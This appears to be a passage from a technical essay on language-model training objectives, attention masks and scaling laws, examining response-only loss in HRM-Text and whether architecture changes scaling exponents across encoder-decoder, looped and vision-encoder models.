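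The recurrent design adds another 8 points to the average at equal compute, about a third of the combined gain from the other two changes. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* had found that the same two-level hierarchy added little in an earlier model for visual puzzles.

### Why fewer predictions can teach more

Call the instruction q and the response a. The loss on the whole text splits into two parts:

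−log P(q, a) = −log P(q) − log P(a | q)

The first part trains the model to guess which question someone will ask, and the second trains it to answer. When the model is in use, the user always supplies the question, so being good at guessing questions matters only if it also helps the model answer them.

The instruction can dominate the loss. Suppose an instruction has 300 tokens and the response has 3, with an average loss of 1 nat on each response token. Lowering the loss on the instruction by just 0.01 nats per token then reduces the total by 3 nats, as much as answering perfectly would. A small model trained on both parts will use most of its capacity to predict passages and question templates. With response-only training, all the error signal comes from the answers, although that signal still changes how the model processes the instruction.

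The earlier sparse-scoring formula for masked encoders can't account for this benefit, because it treats all scored tokens as equally useful. The benefit depends on a real boundary between input and output, as in translation. RedLLM's passages had no such boundary.

### A theoretical argument for bidirectional prompts

*CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (Ding, Levinboim and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical reason why the mask might matter. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. In the paper's setup, each of n examples pairs a list of numbers x_i with a label y_i, and the model has to find weights w that predict the label as w·x.

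With suitable parameters, each layer of a simplified Transformer performs one step of gradient descent. If the examples can all attend to one another, they share a single estimate of w, and each layer updates it with

w ← w + (η/n) × Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i) x_i

where η is the step size and the sum covers all n examples. As layers are added, w approaches the least-squares solution, which has the smallest total squared error. Under a causal mask, example j can use only the first j examples, so every position has its own estimate w_j. With enough layers, these settle at

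w_(j+1) = w_j + (y_(j+1) − w_j·x_(j+1)) x_(j+1) / |x_(j+1)|²

This rule uses each example once and never reduces its step size. Each step fits the newest example exactly, even if that undoes what the model learned from earlier ones. Suppose four examples have input 1 and labels 2, 4, 3 and 7. For another input of 1, the bidirectional model predicts the average label, 4, while the causal model predicts the last one, 7.

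The proof makes strong assumptions. It removes the softmax from attention, sets the parameters by hand and covers only linear regression, with each example at a single position. A trained Transformer could learn a better method, because the final position can attend to every example even under a causal mask. The causal disadvantage can also shrink as the number of examples grows. In a simulation with noise-free labels and inputs centred on zero, the causal error approached zero but took over 100 examples to fall below 0.01.

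Ding and colleagues also tested ordinary Transformers with softmax attention. After training on linear regression, 24-layer models had a squared error of 0.0025 with a bidirectional prefix and 0.016 with a causal mask. They then pretrained decoder-only language models at three sizes and tuned them on FLAN, with each model keeping the same mask in both stages. With five worked examples, the bidirectional model's lead on MMLU grew from 0.8 points at the smallest size (28.8 against 28.0) to 9 points at the largest (39.5 against 30.5). Its lead on BIG-Bench Hard was 2.6, 2.4 and 3.8 points, from the smallest size to the largest.

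All of these language models used span corruption in pretraining, which had also worked poorly for T5's causal decoder. The gap could be smaller for a causal model trained to predict every token. The gains from tuning DecLLM with bidirectional input are better evidence about such models, because DecLLM had ordinary causal pretraining.

A model trained this way depends on the mask. According to the model card, Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B*, output is noticeably worse if the software applies a causal mask to the prompt. For conversations, Wang and colleagues suggest using bidirectional attention within each user message and causal attention for the model's replies. If no message can attend to later ones, a service could still reuse its cache between messages. HRM-Text was trained on single instruction-response pairs, so it is unclear how well this works over many turns.

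### When scoring the instruction helps

Response-only loss is standard in instruction tuning, but it isn't always the best choice. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, tuned pretrained models with the loss on both the instruction and the response, leaving out only fixed template tokens. With Llama 2 7B, this raised the average score on 18 language tasks by 0.5 to 2.5 points for all seven tuning datasets in their main comparison. When they tuned on one set of 13,533 examples with long instructions and short answers, it also raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges the responses, from 4.4 to 9.8 percent.

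The benefit was largest when instructions were much longer than responses or when there were few examples. It was modest on a dataset with 326,000 examples and instructions about half as long as the responses. Shi and colleagues attribute the improvement to less overfitting. After tuning on 1,030 examples, the model trained on both instructions and responses had a higher loss on the training responses than the model trained only on responses (1.45 against 1.37), but a lower loss on responses from another dataset (1.17 against 1.32).

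Much of the benefit of the instruction loss may come from preserving what the model already knew. Untuned Llama 2 averaged 49.3 on the 18 tasks, and response-only tuning lowered this to between 45.3 and 48.8. Adding the instruction loss recovered some or all of the drop, but the tuned model beat the untuned one with only one of the seven tuning datasets. HRM-Text starts from random parameters, so it has no earlier abilities to preserve.

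The two rules of thumb from tuning conflict for HRM-Text. Its data has many long questions with short answers, which favours including the instruction in the loss, but it also has far more examples than any of the tuning datasets, which favours leaving the instruction out. Leaving it out worked much better in the ablation, so the amount of data probably matters more than the length ratio when training from scratch.

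*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) compares 525 tuned models with different weights on prompt and response tokens, and argues for adjusting both weights instead of always setting the prompt's to zero. The HRM-Text ablation compares only full weight and zero weight on the instruction. A small weight might do better than either, though only under a causal mask.

### How far the result reaches

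All the models in the ablation, including those that predicted every token, trained on task data. The comparison therefore shows how to use question-answer data, but not whether it can replace ordinary pretraining. A more useful control would use part of the same compute for general text and the rest for response-only tuning, which is closer to how laboratories usually train. The study also doesn't report loss on general text, so its results can't be plotted on the same curves as DecLLM's or RedLLM's.

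The training data closely resembles the tests. Before the team capped each task's contribution, about 79 percent of the 176.5 billion tokens it had collected came from a group of instruction datasets dominated by FLAN and Tasksource. As in RedLLM's tuning, FLAN includes some of the test tasks, and response-only training gives a model concentrated practice at what these benchmarks measure. This similarity between training data and tests also affects the headline comparison, in which HRM-Text competes with open models that used 96 to 432 times as much compute. That comparison also leaves out the compute used to generate the synthetic part of the training data with other models.

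Leaked test questions are a smaller concern for the ablation. Wang and colleagues looked for runs of 13 tokens that appeared in both the tests and the training data. On DROP, HRM-Text scored 85.5 on the 2,960 questions with the most overlap and 81.1 on the 5,904 with little or none. That difference is far smaller than the gains from changing the objective and the mask. But *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) points out that matching exact runs of tokens misses paraphrases. All the models had access to the same kind of data, but response-only training could make a leaked answer easier to memorise.

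The ablation covers only one model size and a small pool of text. HRM-Text used 40 billion unique tokens, and the ordinary Transformers would have trained on them about four times. Four passes are nearly as good as fresh text under the repetition formula for causal models, so repetition probably doesn't explain the result. The supply of text is a bigger obstacle to using the method at larger scales, because even the full 176.5 billion tokens are only about a tenth of what each RedLLM and DecLLM model processed.

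### Replications since May 2026

Huang (2026) retrained the final 1-billion-parameter model within weeks of its release, in about 38 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 chips, and matched the paper's scores. This result supports the finished recipe but doesn't test how much the objective and the mask each contribute.

In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) independently tested the released HRM-Text model. It scored 58.7 on MMLU (60.7 in the original paper), 78.1 on DROP (82.2) and 84.8 on GSM8K (84.5). It scored zero on HumanEval, a programming test. The researchers also criticise its training data for consisting mainly of multiple-choice tasks.

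Their own model, Mimir, uses the same architecture, response-only loss and bidirectional prefix, with 1.78 billion parameters and more varied data. Its first version scored 56.7 on HumanEval, so HRM-Text probably scored zero because of missing training data rather than a limit of the method. But Mimir scored only 57.5 on MMLU, despite training on about seven times as many tokens as HRM-Text. A quarter of Mimir's text is Danish, and much of the rest asks for free-form answers. This is consistent with the suspicion that HRM-Text's data suited multiple-choice tests unusually well.

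Mimir also offers a possible way around the shortage of instruction data. The team turned about 4 billion tokens per pass of ordinary text into tasks such as continuing a passage, filling in missing spans, repairing errors and reordering paragraphs. The model reads the altered text bidirectionally and learns to predict only the original wording. These tasks bring prefix language modelling and span corruption back into the training mixture. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues think instruction-formatted data may have contributed to Mimir's results, but they did not isolate its effect.

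In *LoopVL*, Qian, Gong and colleagues (2026) reused the recipe for the language part of a model that also processes images. They trained that part on 75 billion tokens of text, 60 billion of them from HRM-Text's data recipe. Their experiments vary the recurrence and size of the network, but not which tokens enter the loss. The evidence that models trained from scratch do better with the loss on responses only than on every token therefore still comes from the original team's six models.

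## Whether architecture changes the slope of the scaling curve

HRM-Text reports gains at only one model size, so they could grow, shrink or vanish at a thousand times the compute. Forecasts for encoder-decoders are similarly uncertain. They depend on the coefficient, which sets the height of a scaling curve on logarithmic axes, and the exponent, which sets its slope. If two families share an exponent, one always needs the same multiple of the other's compute to reach the same loss, but if their exponents differ, that multiple changes as the budget grows and the curves cross somewhere.

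Zhang and colleagues found similar exponents for RedLLM and DecLLM. Any difference between them matters more the further the curves are extrapolated.

### How a small error in slope grows

Suppose that a decoder-only model's loss above the floor is 0.7 nats at 10^20 FLOPs and falls as C^(−0.18), roughly the rate that the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues imply. An encoder-decoder needs twice as much compute to reach that loss. With exponents γ_D for the decoder-only family and γ_E for the encoder-decoder, the compute multiple at a decoder-only budget C is

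k(C) = 2 × (C/10^20)^(γ_D/γ_E − 1)

The table shows what happens three decades (factors of ten) later for five values of γ_E.

| Encoder-decoder exponent | Loss gap at 10^20 FLOPs | Loss gap at 10^23 FLOPs | Compute multiple at 10^23 FLOPs | Curves cross at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 4.7 | 4 × 10^17 |
| 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 3.0 | 8 × 10^14 |
| 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 2.0 | Never |
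| 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 1 × 10^23 |

The loss gap shrinks in every row, including the two in which the encoder-decoder is falling behind. Raising the exponent from 0.19 to 0.20 brings the crossing point forward by a factor of about 500.

As a rule of thumb, an error of δ in an exponent γ changes the compute multiple extrapolated over three orders of magnitude of compute by a factor of about 10^(3δ/γ). With γ = 0.18, an error of 0.01 changes the multiple by a factor of 1.5. Pure power laws leave out the loss floor, so their exponents are smaller and the multiple is more sensitive to errors in them. At γ = 0.06, an error of 0.003 has nearly the same effect.

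### Designs that do scale differently

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, pretrained and fine-tuned over 100 models of ten designs, mostly T5-style encoder-decoders. The ranking of the designs changed with model size. The Evolved Transformer, which was found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary Transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher one at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). The ordinary Transformer had the steepest slope of pretraining performance against FLOPs, at 0.54, compared with 0.44 for the Evolved Transformer and 0.25 for Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute.

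Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones had less text per parameter, and these slopes aren't exponents of a compute-optimal frontier. A single bad run can also largely determine a slope. Switch Transformer, the mixture-of-experts design, has a slope of only 0.23, but its loss rose from 1.56 to 1.62 at the largest size, and Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled that model poorly. The study includes some designs that aren't Transformers but doesn't compare encoder-decoders with decoder-only models. Its lasting contribution is the warning that the best design at one size may not be the best at another.

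Comparisons of Transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks they replaced, give better evidence for a change of slope. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted the loss above a floor of 1.9 nats. The exponent was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats.

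They also trained a Transformer with four components reverted to older forms, including the activation function and the position encoding. Its exponent was 0.089, which they treat as practically the same as 0.093. Even this small difference, if real, would nearly double the compute multiple over six orders of magnitude.

The earlier paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) credited the Transformer with about 20 percent of the efficiency gains from better algorithms, measured on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues put its share at 72 percent at 2023 budgets. Their figure relies on extrapolating from Transformers trained with at most about 2 × 10^17 FLOPs, by the 6ND rule, to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22. At that budget, they estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, or 0.0065, can move the total as low as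 485 or as high as 35,860 times, even when the curve is fixed to match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOPs. The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, so most of the uncertainty comes from the tuning, the assumed loss floor and the data.

The measured efficiency gain also depends on the baseline. If compute budgets keep growing as they have, a mixture-of-experts Transformer appears to gain 63 percent in efficiency each year relative to an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2. Encoder-decoder and decoder-only models could likewise both keep gaining efficiency relative to LSTMs while the efficiency ratio between them stayed constant.

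### A slope can change without the architecture

Gundlach and colleagues also calculated how dividing compute badly between parameters and text affects the slope. Under one of Kaplan and colleagues' early rules, the amount of text grows only as C^0.27. With the original Chinchilla constants, the data penalty then falls as C^(−0.28 × 0.27), or C^(−0.076), and dominates the loss at large budgets. A well-divided budget gives C^(−0.154), so the early rule roughly halves the slope for an otherwise identical model.

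The slope is distorted when the ratio of text to parameters shifts relative to the best ratio as models grow. Training every model on five times the best amount of text, for example, raises the coefficient but does not change the exponent. Zhang and colleagues trained every size of RedLLM and DecLLM on the same amount of text, so the ratio does shift with size. Similar exponents across the finished models are therefore only indirect evidence about the slopes of the two compute-optimal frontiers.

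### The argument that exponents are fixed

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that architecture mostly changes coefficients. In this position paper, they attribute the shape of the loss curve to three general mechanisms:

- As a model's predictions become confident, the softmax makes the error signal fade, so the loss falls as the cube root of training time.
- A model stores more features than its vectors have dimensions. The interference between them falls in proportion to the width m.
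- Layers do similar work and average out one another's errors, so this part of the loss falls in proportion to the number of layers ℓ.

If the amount of text D stands in for training time, the loss is

L = L_0 + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

An ordinary Transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. At the best shape, width and depth both grow as N^(1/3), so the loss above the floor L_0 falls as N^(−1/3). This excess loss then falls with the same exponent in the amount of training text, and with the best split of training compute C between parameters and text, it falls as C^(−1/6).

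The published fits are consistent with exponents of about one third. When Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary for four models in the Pythia family, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The corrected Chinchilla exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are also close to one third. But the three families behind Liu and Gore's fits, Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer, are all decoder-only models of fairly similar design, so their agreement can't show that a different architecture would have the same exponents.

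The formula gives a rough prediction for encoder-decoders, although this step goes beyond the paper. Solving for the compute needed to reach a given loss shows that it is proportional to

c_m² × c_ℓ × c_D³

An encoder-decoder with equal stacks, trained with prefix language modelling, makes about as many predictions per FLOP as a decoder-only model of the same size, but each token passes through half as many layers. If the encoder does nothing to compensate, c_ℓ doubles and the compute multiple is 2. A useful encoder would lower the multiple, but on this theory it would still be the same at every budget.

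Liu and Gore acknowledge rival theories, many of which attribute the exponents to the statistics of the training data. Some of those also give architecture no role, while in others the exponent depends on both architecture and data.

### Growing a model during training

Liu and Gore expect looped Transformers, which run the same layers several times, to change the coefficients but not the exponents, as long as the underlying mechanisms stay the same. A few months later, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tested such designs in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They trained eight kinds of decoder-only model at budgets from about 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, and tuned the settings and the ratio of text to parameters separately for each.

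Two of their changes are new here. The boundary operator rescales a token's vector between groups of layers and adds back the output of the first group. Model growth starts with two copies of the middle layers and duplicates them partway through training to make four. The table shows how many times as much compute an ordinary Transformer needs to match each design.

| Design | At 10^18 FLOPs | At 10^20 FLOPs |
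|---|---|---|
| More layers | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| More layers and boundary operator | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| More layers, boundary operator and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The last design raises the exponent by only 5 percent, from 0.1113 to 0.1168. The multiples in the table are stronger evidence than the exponents because they come from interpolating between losses that the models reached, so they don't depend on an assumed loss floor. The effect could still fade at larger budgets, and Liu and Gore's theory concerns large, well-trained models, so the two papers don't strictly contradict each other.

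As a check, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with growth at eight times the largest budget in their fits. Its loss was 0.03 nats lower than predicted. They estimate a multiple of 1.8 at this budget and project 2.7 at 10^25 FLOPs. Both figures rely on an extrapolated curve for the ordinary Transformer, which could also predict too high a loss.

Their tuning experiments are more relevant to encoder-decoders than the growth method is. When they gave the boundary-operator model the settings tuned for an ordinary Transformer, its gain in slope disappeared. Zhang and colleagues used one peak learning rate and batch size for all their models, which could hide or create a slope difference of that size between RedLLM and DecLLM.

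The team explains its results by "computational depth", the number of layers that meaningfully affect a prediction. Encoder-decoders process nearby text with only part of their layers, but this may not make them lose ground with scale. Adding layers without the operator or growth gave a constant advantage of 1.08, which suggests that having fewer layers would put a model behind by a fixed factor, as in Liu and Gore's theory.

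### A crossover that depends on what counts as compute

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, report a much larger difference in slope between two kinds of model that take in both images and text. One passes each image through a pretrained vision encoder of about 400 million parameters before the language model processes it. The other feeds image patches straight into the language model. Both use the same eleven sizes of mixture-of-experts decoder, with 71 million to 2.4 billion active parameters.

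On sequences with images, the loss above a shared floor fell as training compute grew, with an exponent of 0.300 for models with an encoder and 0.378 for models without one. At 10^21 FLOPs, the largest budget in the fit, the encoder-free models needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss. If the fitted curves continue to hold, the encoder-free models would overtake the others at 6.1 × 10^21 FLOPs, with an 80 percent interval from 4.2 × 10^21 to 1.0 × 10^22. On text alone, the exponents were almost the same, at 0.098 with an encoder and 0.097 without.

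These figures count only the decoder's FLOPs. Adding the encoder's changes the comparison considerably:

| FLOPs counted | Exponent with encoder | Exponent without encoder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder only | 0.300 | 0.378 | 0.078 |
| Decoder and vision encoder | 0.362 | 0.378 | 0.016 |

The encoder is the same size in every model, so it adds proportionally more compute to a small run than to a large one. If it adds 60 percent to the smallest run and 8 percent to the largest, a tenfold range of decoder compute becomes a 6.75-fold range of total compute. The loss falls by the same amount over this narrower range, so an exponent of 0.300 becomes 0.362. These percentages are invented, but they reproduce the published change.

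Counting the encoder also moves the crossover to a lower compute level, because at equal decoder FLOPs the design with an encoder has used more total compute. Chen, Ni and colleagues conclude that the crossover is at or below 6.1 × 10^21 FLOPs but don't calculate a new figure. Extending the 0.362 slope would be a mistake, because the encoder's share of the compute shrinks towards zero as the decoder grows, and the slope drifts back towards 0.300.

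The result provides little evidence about encoder-decoder language models. Their encoders grow with the decoder and start from random parameters, while this vision encoder has a fixed size and is pretrained. Neither way of counting compute includes that pretraining. The crossover is also at six times the largest budget in the fit, which covers a tenfold range of compute, although leaving out any single budget keeps the estimate between 4.3 × 10^21 and 9.8 × 10^21.

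The accounting problem carries over to text. The compute estimates for RedLLM and DecLLM leave out the output layer and the attention comparisons, which take up a far larger share of the compute in small models. That omission would turn an exponent of 0.19 into 0.18. The error largely cancels when it is the same for both families, but omitting more compute for one of them would look like a difference in slope.

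### How far the measured budgets reach

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. It also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 came out in 2025, so the largest runs may now use far more compute than it did.

The table compares Grok 4's training budget with the largest budget in each encoder-decoder study. Most of the budgets are estimates based on model size and token count. It leaves out encoder-decoders converted from finished decoder-only models and the translation studies, which mainly matched models by parameter count.

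| Study | Largest budget (FLOPs) | Grok 4's budget is larger by a factor of | Evidence about the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double decoder, Alexander and colleagues | 6 × 10^17 | 800 million | Five sizes and five amounts of text |
| T5 | 2 × 10^19 | 20 million | None, essentially one budget |
| Block diffusion, Wang, He and colleagues | 3 × 10^20 | 1.7 million | IsoFLOP curves and one larger test |
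| UL2 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 330,000 | Two budgets |
| BigScience | 5 × 10^21 | 100,000 | One main budget |
| RedLLM 8B | 4 × 10^22 | 12,000 | Five sizes and intermediate checkpoints |
| DecLLM 8B | 9 × 10^22 | 6,000 | Five sizes and intermediate checkpoints |
| T5Gemma 2B-2B, from scratch | 10 × 10^22 | 5,000 | Benchmark scores only |

The studies that measure slope best mostly fall well below the top of this range. RedLLM and DecLLM are the exception, but their slopes are sensitive to small errors in loss. By the Chinchilla formula, the 8B RedLLM's loss is only about 0.26 nats above the irreducible loss. An error of 0.01 nats in its loss would change the slope calculated from the smallest and largest RedLLM by about 0.009.

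An error of that size changes the compute multiple by about 12 percent over one further decade of compute, so it is reasonable to expect DecLLM's lead on the compute-optimal frontier to persist to about 4 × 10^23 FLOPs if both families keep the same training recipe. Successful tests of extrapolation have covered less than a decade. The block-diffusion models matched their predicted loss gaps at three times the fitted budget, although their compute multiples had already grown. The vision study predicted text losses to within about 1 percent at five times the budgets in its test fit, and the model-growth run used eight times the fitted budget.

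Grok 4's training compute is four orders of magnitude larger than RedLLM's. If the multiple were 2 at RedLLM's largest budget, an exponent difference of up to 0.01 in either direction would put it between about 1.2 and 3.4 at Grok 4's budget, and a difference of up to 0.02 would put it between 0.8 and 6.3. The existing measurements can't distinguish between these cases, so they don't show whether an encoder-decoder would be ahead or far behind at the scale of the largest current models.
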